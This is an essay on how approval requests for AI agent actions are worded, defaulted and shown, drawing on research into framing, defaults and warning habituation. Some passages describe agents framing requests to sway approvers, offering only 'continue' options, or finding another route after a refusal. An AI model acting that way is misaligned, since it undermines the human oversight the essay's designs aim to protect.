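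The application can prevent this by writing the question itself, from a fixed pattern that contains the agent's name, a plain verb for the action, and the number and kind of things affected. The verb has to come from the tool call, so that a deletion is always "delete" whatever the agent calls it in its explanation. "No" should always mean that the action doesn't happen. A fixed pattern still leaves open whether to describe the outcome as 240 records lost or 11,760 kept.

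A firm could also use Rugg's method to estimate how many of its approvers lack a firm view. It could show them past requests, so that their answers have no effect, and ask half of them whether to allow each action and the other half whether to stop it. If 70% would allow a deletion and 25% would stop it, about 5% lack a firm view. If the figures are 50% and 20%, about 30% lack one, and the firm should give approvers more information about such deletions or send the requests to people who know the data.

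## Gain and loss descriptions of the same outcome

Records-helper's deletion would remove 240 of the table's 12,000 customers and leave 11,760. Its request to Maria could truthfully say "keeps 98% of rows" or "deletes 240 rows". Unlike switching from "allow" to "forbid", choosing between these descriptions doesn't change the question or what "yes" means, but it may still change her answer.

When people respond differently to two descriptions of the same outcome, psychologists call the change a framing effect. To test for one, a researcher writes two descriptions that must both be true if either is, and shows each to a different, randomly chosen group. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference. "Remove inactive accounts" and "delete customers who have an open refund claim" would not work as a pair, because a customer can be inactive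 without waiting for a refund. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, calls pairs like this, which aren't equivalent, emphasis framing, since each description highlights a different aspect.

### Three kinds of framing effect

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted framing effects into three kinds. Attribute framing describes a single feature in positive or negative terms, as when a shop labels the same beef "80% lean" or "20% fat". Goal framing describes the results of an action either as what a person gains by taking it or as what she loses by not taking it. In risky choice framing, people choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble, and the researcher describes both as gains or both as losses.

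| Kind | Gain description | Loss description |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Keeps 11,760 of 12,000 rows | Deletes 240 of 12,000 rows |
| Goal | If you approve, the sales report will be accurate | If you refuse, the sales report will stay wrong |
| Risky choice, with 600 damaged rows | Repair A saves 200 rows; repair B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving none | Repair A loses 400 rows; repair B has a 1/3 chance of losing none and a 2/3 chance of losing all 600 |

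Maria usually judges one proposed action, so attribute framing matches an approval request most closely. But most of the careful research is about risky choices.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing experiment. Students imagined that a disease would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

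| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are: 28% |
| Loss wording | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two groups had the same choice. Most people who read about survivors preferred the certain option, and most who read about deaths preferred the gamble.

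Kahneman and Tversky explained this with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. "Saved" makes 600 deaths the reference point, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" makes it zero deaths. Each further gain or loss also matters less than the one before, much as the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120. Finally, losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A commonly used version of the formula is:

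v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

With the gain wording, saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving 600 is worth about 278, and a one-third chance of that is worth 93, so the certain option wins. With the loss wording, 400 certain deaths are worth about −438. Six hundred deaths are worth −627, and a two-thirds chance of that is worth −418, which is slightly less bad, so the gamble wins. The factor of 2.25 applies to both losses and cancels out. The switch comes from the bend in the curve. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves out.)

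Taken literally, the theory predicts that everyone in a group will choose the same option, but about a quarter of each group chose the other one. Kühberger points out that the theory also can't explain why people like beef better when it is described as "80% lean", because the shopper isn't choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble.

### Patients, physicians and the pull of certainty

Expertise might protect people from framing effects. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), working with Tversky, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some respondents got these survival figures:

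| Of 100 people treated | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Live through the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others saw the same figures presented as deaths, with 10 people dying during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Radiation was preferred by 18% of those who saw the survival figures and 44% of those who saw the deaths. According to *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986), the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians or business students with statistical training than for patients.

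This is a reason not to assume that the data team would be immune to a phrase that sways Maria. But the physicians had only the figures on the page, whereas a database administrator who gets a request to delete 240 rows can look them up.

*Describing treatment effects to patients*, a later review of 40 experiments on medical information, found that people preferred surgery 1.51 times as often when they read about survival as when they read about deaths. McNeil's figures give a similar ratio of 1.46 (82% to 56%).

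Tversky and Kahneman think radiation gained support because cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero feels like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. A description can also make an outcome seem certain when it isn't. In another of their 1981 experiments, people chose between a certain $30 and an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before a first stage that had a 75% chance of ending the game. 74% chose the "certain" $30. When the researchers combined the two stages into a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which kept the overall odds and prizes the same, only 42% chose the $30.

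The request "If tonight's backup completes, no data will be lost" has the same structure. If the backup fails one night in four, Maria is accepting a 25% chance of losing the rows, but the sentence draws her attention to the case where nothing goes wrong.

### How large the effect is

Kühberger reports that in more than 40 experiments similar to the disease problem, 63% of people chose the certain option with the gain wording and 41% with the loss wording, a difference of 22 points, less than half the original 50. Across many kinds of risky choice, the average effect is 0.52 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish only positive results. The effect has held up better than most findings in psychology. For the disease problem, Klein and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and a study of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found about 0.61.

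The evidence on the other two kinds is weaker. For goal framing, reviews of persuasive messages found effects of around 0.10 standard deviations, and most were indistinguishable from zero. So if an agent warns Maria about what she would lose by refusing, the loss wording itself probably does little to persuade her.

Kühberger knows of only one review that pools results on attribute framing, and it covers attitudes and intentions towards food. Across 25 studies, the gain wording improved people's attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but their intentions by only 0.05. Clicking "Approve" is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Maria might think better of the deletion after reading "keeps 98% of rows" and still give the same answer. Experiments that only ask people to rate a request could therefore greatly overstate the effect of wording on approvals.

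A firm probably can't avoid framing effects by choosing approvers who are good with numbers, because skill with numbers makes little difference to how much framing affects people. Researchers have also found no consistent link between people's thinking styles and how much framing affects them.

### The case that framing effects are irrational

Many psychologists and economists have treated these results as proof that people choose irrationally. The argument runs as follows:

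1. If two descriptions are equivalent, a rational person will have the same preference under both.
2. "200 of the 600 will be saved" and "400 of the 600 will die" are equivalent.
3. People prefer the certain option under one description and the gamble under the other.
4. Therefore these people are not choosing rationally.

Tversky and Kahneman use the term "invariance" for the principle that describing the same options differently shouldn't change which one a person prefers. They compare a change of description to a change of viewpoint, which shouldn't change which of two mountains a person judges to be taller.

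The experiments compare groups, so they don't show any particular person switching. But if the groups were alike, at least 50% of people would have changed their choice with the wording, since 72% chose the certain option under one wording and 22% under the other. The same calculation for the later experiments gives a minimum of 22%.

#### Whether "200" means exactly 200

David Mandel argues that the two descriptions are not equivalent, because people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved" and "400 will die" as "at least 400 will die". If so, the certain option is better when it is described as a gain than as a loss, and it makes sense to prefer it only in the first case. When Mandel asked 147 people how they understood the number in a similar problem, 64% chose "at least" and 30% chose "exactly".

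If he is right, adding "exactly" should remove the effect. In his own experiment, the gap in support for the certain option fell from 32 points (58% against 26%) to 16 points (59% against 43%), but with about 38 people in each group, the drop could have been chance. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong framing effect. A colleague of theirs had found 63% against 25% among 250 students when he ran the problem in class with "exactly".

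Stating both halves of the outcome, that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not, also rules out the reading "at least 200". DeKay (2026) tested this in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* with 1,697 American adults, using scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

| Description of the certain option | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Difference |
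|---|---|---|---|
| One half only, as in the original | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both halves | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |

Completing the descriptions reduced the effect by more than half but didn't eliminate it. Earlier researchers had mostly reported that complete descriptions eliminated the effect, but their samples usually had fewer than 100 people. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, had already found a remaining effect in a smaller sample. So the incomplete descriptions that Mandel blames explain a good part of the switch in the disease problem, but not all of it.

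DeKay's experiment also showed that selective description can greatly change people's choices. In the terms of the disease problem, when the certain option was described only by the 200 people saved and the gamble only by the chance that nobody would be saved, participants chose the gamble 11.3% of the time. This rose to 82.3% when the certain option was described only by the 400 deaths and the gamble only by the chance that nobody would die. An agent that could choose which half of each option to mention would have much more influence than one that could only swap "saved" for "die".

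#### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie accept that the descriptions are logically equivalent but argue that invariance applies only if they also give the listener the same information, which they often don't in conversation. People tend to describe a thing by whichever feature is greater than they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full probably expected it to be emptier, and someone who reports that 200 people were saved suggests that this is a good result. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that it can be irrational to ignore the wording.

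In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so the wording carries no information about the outcome. But participants may not know this, and they are used to inferring things from how people word a description, which works well outside experiments.

Research on animals suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. In an experiment that Kühberger describes, starlings learned to expect either one food pellet or seven, then chose between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Four is a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven. The birds' choices followed the same pattern as people's, even though there was no speaker to interpret. But the starlings had received different amounts of food beforehand, so the result is better evidence for the idea of a reference point than for the claim that people respond irrationally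 to two descriptions of the same facts.

#### When neither answer is wrong

McKenzie and colleagues also question whether a rational person always has a preference that different wording could reverse. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. If she buys it for $15 after reading one description but declines after reading another, both choices are consistent with her preferences.

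Maria may be equally undecided about how many lapsed customers a clearer sales report is worth, and if so, the defense clears her of inconsistency. But the deletion is wrong however she values the report, because three of the 240 customers are waiting for refunds.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under different descriptions, even when they know that the descriptions refer to the same thing. In his example from Greek tragedy, Agamemnon can see killing his daughter Iphigenia as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murdering his child. The first description gives him a genuine reason to kill her and the second a genuine reason not to, and he would understand his situation less well if he ignored either.

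Kühberger replies that this is much harder to defend when the descriptions are a "70% success" rate and a "30% failure" rate. McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez doesn't use the idea to explain simple risky choices like the disease problem. Bermúdez's idea fits the earlier point that Maria might approve a deletion under one description and not another, since "tidying the sales report" and "erasing the evidence of three debts" give her different reasons. But "keeps 11,760 of 12,000 rows" gives her no reason beyond those she gets from "deletes 240 of 12,000 rows".

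I think Sher and McKenzie matter most for approvals among the four critics. Under their account, responding to a frame is reasonable only if the speaker's choice of frame is a reliable guide, and an agent's choice may not be.

### When an agent chooses the description

If a colleague on the data team writes "We'd keep 98% of the rows", Maria can infer that he probably expected a cleanup to remove more, or considers the loss minor. An agent's wording may have other causes. The developer may have typed "keeps {n}% of rows" into a template that appears on every deletion. The model may have repeated a phrase from Maria's instruction, or used one common in its training text.

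Even a phrase that reflects the agent's assessment of the action can mislead the approver, because an agent that has overlooked the refund claims is likely to describe the deletion as positively as it would a harmless one.

The figures in the next table are invented to show how much the choice between a gain and a loss description matters. They assume that a gain description increases people's readiness to approve by half a standard deviation, slightly less than the usual effect in the disease problem.

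| Requests with a gain description | Approve acceptable | Approve unacceptable | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.50 |
| All, because of a template | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| Only the acceptable ones, from a well-informed colleague | 93% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Only the unacceptable ones, from an agent that has overlooked the harm | 84% | 69% | 0.5 | −0.75 |

Maria's habit of treating a favorable description as good news helps her when a well-informed colleague chooses the description. The other two cases work as they did for softly worded questions. A favorable description on every request only shifts c, while one used only for bad requests lowers d′. Real speakers are never this consistent, so the actual differences would be smaller.

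She can't easily tell which of these cases she is in. If the agent writes like a thoughtful colleague, she may read its phrasing as she would a colleague's.

"Keeps 98% of rows" and "deletes 240 rows" also differ in more than gain and loss. One is a percentage and the other is a count, and neither gives the size of the table, so they aren't even equivalent. Keeping 98% could mean losing 2 rows of 100 or 20,000 of a million. To find out what moves approvers, a researcher would have to vary the two features separately:

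| | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Count | keeps 11,760 of 12,000 rows | deletes 240 of 12,000 rows |
| Percentage | keeps 98% of 12,000 rows | deletes 2% of 12,000 rows |

I would guess that "deletes 2%" gets nearly as many approvals as "keeps 98%", because 2% looks small. If so, the use of a percentage would explain many of the approvals, and a developer would fix very little by replacing "keeps" with "deletes".

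### Remedies

DeKay's results suggest that giving people both descriptions removes a little over half of the framing effect. James Druckman had earlier reported that the effect disappeared when he described the certain option in the disease problem as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die".

With medical treatments, however, people who see both descriptions sometimes choose like people who see only one. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death rates leaned towards surgery, as did people who saw only survival rates. In an earlier experiment with lung cancer figures, patients who saw both chose as if they had seen only the death rates. Giving both descriptions is still more honest than giving one, but a firm can't assume that it makes a request neutral.

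Asking people to think harder also helps somewhat. Kühberger cites experiments in which the framing effect grew under time pressure and shrank when researchers made participants deliberate. An application could ask Maria to type one reason against the deletion before she approves it. She might find the refund claims while looking for a reason, but she might also type "none" every time.

Teaching people the principle of invariance seems less promising. McKenzie and colleagues report that participants often don't find it unreasonable to give different answers to different frames, and that arguments for and against the principle hardly change their minds.

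Direct experience may work better than any wording. In research that Kühberger describes, the effect of attribute framing shrank or vanished once people had tried the product instead of only reading about it. For Maria, the closest equivalent to tasting the beef is opening a sample of the 240 records, which could lead her to the refund claims, as could looking for a reason against the deletion. Giving her both halves of the outcome can at best keep the wording from influencing her answer, since neither number contains any information about the customers.

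Tversky and Kahneman (1986) suggest translating every description into one standard form before anyone compares the options. People rarely do this for themselves, even when the arithmetic is easy. In one of their experiments, 150 people faced two choices at once: a certain gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and a certain loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the certain loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are better in every case. When the researchers showed 86 people the combined totals, all 86 chose the better pair.

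An application that already counts the rows and writes the question can also give Maria both numbers: "Delete 240 of 12,000 customer records. 11,760 will remain." The developer still has to decide which number comes first. A simple rule is to always start with what the tool call changes, such as the rows it will delete or restore, so that the agent can't choose the order that sounds better.

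## Answer options and defaults

The way the developer presents the answer options may change Maria's answer, even if the request gives her every fact she needs and asks a plain question such as "Delete 240 of 12,000 customer records? 11,760 will remain." The developer could highlight "Delete" so that the Enter key chooses it, call the buttons "OK" and "Cancel", put the refusal in a menu, or mark one answer as recommended.

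### When nobody changes anything

A default is what happens if the person changes nothing. The obvious kind is a preselected button, but an approval system also needs defaults for a request that nobody answers, a reply it can't interpret, and an action that the developer forgot to classify.

According to *Human in the Loop*, a guide for the software kit Strands Agents, a call that needs approval runs by default only if the person answers "y" or "yes". A reply of "OK, go ahead" would therefore cancel the call, unless the developer has set another rule.

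Pulumi has a riskier default for unclassified actions. Its approval requests have an optional sensitivity label, and a request without one counts as "regular". In "Balanced" mode, the system approves regular operations automatically and asks a person only about sensitive ones. If a developer forgets to label a dangerous operation, the system approves it without asking anyone.

Tools also have defaults. Suppose the deletion tool also removes each customer's invoices unless the agent turns this off. If the request lists only the arguments that records-helper supplied, Maria won't learn about the invoices. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that operates apps and pauses when the user has a choice to make. Its instructions address this problem by requiring it to tell the user about values the app has already filled in and explain what accepting them would mean.

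### How far a default moves people

In a well-known organ donation experiment, some people would be donors unless they opted out, some would be donors only if they opted in, and the rest had to choose with nothing preselected. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) gives the results:

| Default | Chose to donate |
|---|---|
| Donor | 82% |
| None | 79% |
| Not a donor | 42% |

Nearly all of the difference came from the default of not donating. Most people were already willing to donate, so preselecting "donor" could add few donors. Similarly, if people would approve most requests, preselecting refusal would probably change many more answers than preselecting approval.

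*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default, instead of requiring people to opt in to it, increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). Where people could only take or decline an option, the average increase was 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. The default significantly increased uptake in 46 datasets, had no significant effect in 10, and significantly reduced uptake in 2.

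### Effort, implied advice and the status quo

Defaults have three common explanations. The first is effort, since keeping the preselected answer takes less work than changing it. The second is implied advice, since people take the preselected answer as a recommendation from the form's designer. The third is that people treat the default as something they already have, so prospect theory predicts that they will give extra weight to what they would lose by switching.

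Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design involved implied advice, a status quo and effort. Defaults had larger effects in studies rated higher for implied advice or the status quo, but the ratings for effort made no detectable difference. This evidence is indirect, because the coders were judging descriptions of forms and couldn't observe what participants were thinking. The result for the status quo fell just short of significance in a stricter analysis, and most of the variation between studies remained unexplained.

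The remedy depends on which account applies. If effort is the problem, the developer can make both answers take one click. That won't help if Maria reads a highlighted "Delete" as advice from the data team. The highlight comes from a template and isn't based on this deletion, but she may follow it because she trusts the team. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

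The wording can also change what counts as the status quo. When Maria is asked "Delete these records?", keeping them is the status quo, and approving means giving them up. "Cleanup scheduled for 18:00. Stop it?" makes the cleanup the status quo, so she has to give it up to save the records, even though all 12,000 rows are still in the table.

### The dispute over nudges

A default is one kind of nudge, a change to how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Critics soon argued that this average was too high because many studies in which nudges failed had not been published.

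*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the data and reduced the average effect to 0.04. The estimate for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43. The paper called the evidence for this group undecided. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. It made an exception for defaults but cited the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues as support, so the exception does not independently confirm that meta-analysis.

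Jachimowicz and colleagues had looked for publication bias themselves. They estimated that eight studies were missing and that adding them would increase the effect to 0.80, but they advised caution because their tests are less reliable when results vary this much.

*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in a much larger body of work that also covered incentives and training. Across 269 meta-analyses, the average fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction.

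Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) defends the original studies. It argues that the near-zero averages depend on an assumption that true effects are distributed symmetrically, which implies many unpublished negative results. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive, and the average positive effect is still 0.26 or 0.44 after correction, depending on the model. But an average of only the positive effects would be above zero even if nudges backfired as often as they worked. The stronger point, which Data Colada had also made, is that one average means little when the interventions are so different, with the data including nudges such as a cafeteria serving larger portions.

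Defaults probably have some effect on approvals, and an effect of 0.68 standard deviations is probably near the top of the plausible range. The next table starts from the invented rates for a bare request and assumes that 10 requests in 1,000 are unacceptable. It places the version with no preselected answer halfway between the two defaults, which are 0.68 standard deviations apart.

| Preselected answer | Approve acceptable | Approve unacceptable | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
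|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 95% | 72% | 7.2 | 52 |
| None | 90% | 60% | 6.0 | 99 |
| Refuse | 83% | 47% | 4.7 | 171 |

By assumption, d′ is 1.03 in all three rows, since a default that never varies shifts only c. Preselecting refusal prevents 1.3 wrong approvals and adds 72 wrong refusals. If the two defaults are only 0.12 apart, preselecting refusal results in 5.8 wrong approvals and 110 wrong refusals, nearly the same as preselecting nothing.

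### What the buttons say

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The versions varied features such as how polite the request was and whether the button labels made clear that people could decline.

In Böhme and Köpsell's experiment, fewer people consented when the request was polite or when the buttons pointed to a voluntary decision. The politeness result differs from earlier findings in social psychology that politeness makes people more likely to agree. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and whether people opened the online help to tell considered answers from automatic ones. They attribute the automatic acceptance to people having had to accept so many licence agreements that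 they treated anything similar the same way.

A request with the buttons "OK" and "Cancel" looks like hundreds of dialogs that Maria has already clicked through. "Cancel" is also ambiguous, since it might cancel the deletion, the request or the whole task. "Delete 240 records" and "Keep all records" describe the two results, and Maria would see the word "delete" even if she went straight to the buttons. The experiment gives some reason to expect that unfamiliar buttons would make her less ready to approve. It can't show whether they would help her tell good deletions from bad ones, because the consent dialog had no correct answer.

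Developers may leave the button labels open. Pulumi's published message format accepts any list of labels and doesn't require one that means no, so an agent could offer only "Continue" and "Continue without backup". If the application writes the question itself to keep the agent from softening it, it should write the button labels too.

### When refusing takes more work

Cookie banners often present lopsided choices, such as a large "Accept all" button beside a small link to the settings. Experiments have found that replacing the refusal button with a link raises acceptance more than highlighting the "accept" button does. Putting an option behind extra clicks also strongly discourages people from choosing it.

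Designs that steer people towards accepting have less effect on those who accept everything anyway. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 228 people using cookie banners that encouraged acceptance through defaults, visual emphasis or obstacles to refusing. Most participants agreed to every request, so these features had little room to increase acceptance.

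Larger experiments can measure smaller effects, but like the consent dialog, they have no correct answer to compare people's choices with. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested consent notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site over four months. The notices varied in position, number of choices, and which choice was highlighted or preselected.

Approval requests can have the same imbalance, as with Gumloop's one-word approvals or a form that requires a written reason only for a refusal. If Maria is unsure and busy, approving the request is the fastest way to get it off her screen. She may also put it off, which is safe only if no answer counts as a refusal.

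A firm can also make approving take more effort. Strands Agents lets a developer require the person to type "confirm" before a call runs. This could stop an accidental click, but Maria would type the same word for every action, so it doesn't make her look at this one. Having to type "delete 240" would at least make her read the number.

### An answer marked as recommended

Some agents now mark an answer as recommended when they ask the user a question. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is instructed to put its recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to the label, according to a third-party copy of its instructions on uithub, a website that displays code and text from public projects. If more people chose that option, it would be unclear whether its position or its label was responsible.

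A recommendation can be useful when the agent knows more than the user about the options. If records-helper asks whether to save an archive as a spreadsheet or a database file, Maria may reasonably take its advice. But when the agent asks her to approve an action it chose, the label "Approve (Recommended)" adds no information, because the proposal already implies that the agent favors the action.

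By contrast, if the application ran a separate check and recommended refusal only when it found an open claim, the label would help Maria as often as the check was right.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a related risk of having agents ask questions. In the study, 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask about their preferences first. Some of the assistant's answers broke a constraint the person had set. People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they also spent less time reviewing the result and accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a part of the decision the questions had covered.

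Suppose records-helper asks Maria how long a customer has to be inactive before being deleted, and she chooses "five years". An hour later, it asks to delete customers who have been inactive for three. She may not check the period, because she remembers settling it. Showing her earlier answer next to the date in the command could help. Zheng and colleagues didn't test "recommended" labels, so the effect of these labels on an agent's approval request is still unknown.

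### Answers besides yes and no

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent works. Some offer only yes and no. The most common design also lets people save their answer for later requests. LangChain's software also lets people edit the action. The coding agent Devin lets them attach comments when they approve a plan. Administrators of the coding tool Cursor can allow an action, allow it with a warning, require a further check, or deny it.

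For Maria, the most useful additions would be these:

| Answer | What happens | When she needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the action | Records-helper deletes 237 customers and keeps the 3 with refund claims | The action is nearly right |
| Ask for more information | The deletion waits while the application finds the answer | She can't yet judge it |
| Refuse this action | Records-helper may look for another way to do the cleanup | The task is right but this step is wrong |
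| Refuse the whole approach | Records-helper stops trying to remove customers | No version of this step would be acceptable |

The last two options are easy to confuse, and Salerno and colleagues suggested separating them in their practitioners' survey. After an ordinary refusal, OpenAI's kit lets the model plan a different step. Records-helper might then blank out the 240 customers' names and addresses instead of deleting the rows, which would be just as bad if Maria wanted to keep the customer records. If she could refuse the whole approach, the agent would have to record that decision and stop looking for alternatives.

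A raw database command is of little use to an approver who wants to edit the action, but she could remove names from a list of the 240 customers. The list also has a default. If every customer starts out ticked for deletion, she has to find the three exceptions. If none does, she has to find the 237 to delete and will probably give up.

Asking the approver to tick the customers to keep might produce a different list from asking her to tick those to delete. Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) note in *Framing the Default* that people who choose an option and people who reject one don't always end up with the same preference. After any edit, the application should recount the rows and display the new action before it runs.

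The option to ask for more information needs rules about who answers. If Maria asks whether any customers have open claims, the application should query the claims table itself, because records-helper may repeat its mistake. If her question requires judgment, such as whether the sales report needs the deletion, the application should send it to someone on the data team.

### When the right answer is missing

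Maria can't answer correctly if her only options are yes and no. Approving the request would strand three customers, and refusing it would leave 237 records that should be removed. The correct answer is to approve a changed version. Without that option, she would probably choose the smaller mistake, and the firm's log would record a clear approval or refusal that she didn't really mean. An experiment that sorts every request into acceptable and unacceptable would also miss this problem.

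A longer list of options may not help if every option includes the same action. "Delete now", "Delete tonight" and "Delete and email me a report" all delete the same records. LangChain's *ASK_USER_SYSTEM_PROMPT* instructs agents to use multiple choice when the options are clear and a text box when the user needs to answer freely. But a model that has misunderstood the task may treat the options as clear when its list omits the one Maria wants.

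*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) tested menus that people use to report problems with an AI's answers. Most participants found a list of eight problems a reasonable length, and several wanted an "Other" option at the end. Usability evaluators thought "Other" without a text box could put off even people who would never have chosen it, because it suggested the company wanted only predictable answers. Many participants didn't realize they could select more than one capsule-shaped button, and checkboxes made this clearer to more of them. An approver could similarly fail to realize that they can both refuse a deletion and ask a question.

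A text box is useful only if the software handles the reply safely. If Maria types "yes, but keep the three with refund claims", Strands Agents' standard rule counts this as a refusal, so nothing is deleted and Maria loses only time. Software that checked only for the word "yes" would delete all 240. The best response is to turn her reply into an edited action and ask her to confirm it.

### When refusal should be the default

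Treating silence as refusal usually burdens approvers less than preselecting refusal, because it affects only requests that nobody answers. A preselected refusal affects every approver who sees the request, and they must override it to approve a good action.

Whether silence should mean refusal depends on what each mistake would cost. Refusal is the better default when:

p × L > (1 − p) × W

Here p is the chance that an unanswered request is bad, and L and W are the losses from a wrong approval and a wrong refusal. Suppose a wrong deletion would take 40 hours to repair, while a wrong refusal would waste five minutes because records-helper can resend the request tomorrow. Refusal is then the better default even if only 1 in 480 unanswered requests is bad.

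If records-helper moves the rows to an archive and Maria can restore them in ten minutes, refusing by default makes sense only if more than a third of unanswered requests are bad. Below that rate, refusal mostly delays harmless work. Both examples are invented. A firm would have to estimate the share of bad requests, p, from requests that people had ignored, which may be worse than average or merely less interesting.

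Refusal also isn't always the safe outcome. Suppose a faulty cleanup will delete customer records at midnight and records-helper asks, "Stop tonight's deletion?" If nobody answers and the system treats silence as no, the records are lost, and that loss is W. The agent should be able to pause the deletion until somebody replies. Treating silence as no is also harmful when an invoice will incur a large penalty unless the agent pays it tonight. The firm can't pause that deadline, so it has to find another approver.

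When Maria is at her desk, the developer can leave both answers unselected, so that pressing Enter does nothing until she chooses one. She might still choose badly, but the firm wouldn't mistake a stray keystroke for her decision.

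## How often people are asked, and about how much at once

The best request the application can send Maria names the right agent and shows the exact call, both row counts and the three open refund claims. None of this can affect her answer if she clicks "Delete" without reading it.

The next table starts from the invented approval rates for unacceptable actions, which are 60% with a bare request and 30% with a useful added field. It assumes Maria approves whatever she doesn't read.

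| Requests Maria reads | Approves unacceptable, bare request | Approves unacceptable, added field | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Half | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 93% | 3 points |

If she reads one request in ten, the field loses nine tenths of its value, and the firm might gain more by asking her less often than by rewriting the request again.

### Habituation to security warnings

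Habituation is the decline in attention to a message that a person has seen many times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a common explanation, which is that people form a mental model of a message when they first see it. The brain automatically compares later messages with this model, and when one is similar, people rely on the model and pay less attention to the message. This is a bad way to read approval requests, because a harmless deletion and a harmful one may differ in a single number.

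Most of the early evidence came from short sessions in which people saw many warnings. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which a dialog was repeated rapidly before its text changed, and only 14% of people noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. Another team found that people remembered their answer to one warning and repeated it for the next, even when the risk had changed. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* reports a study in which attention to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures.

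Researchers then looked for habituation in the brain, parts of which respond less when people see the same image again. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) studied this effect with security warnings. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that habituation continued across a five-day working week. The 2018 paper, which combined brain scans with eye tracking, found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

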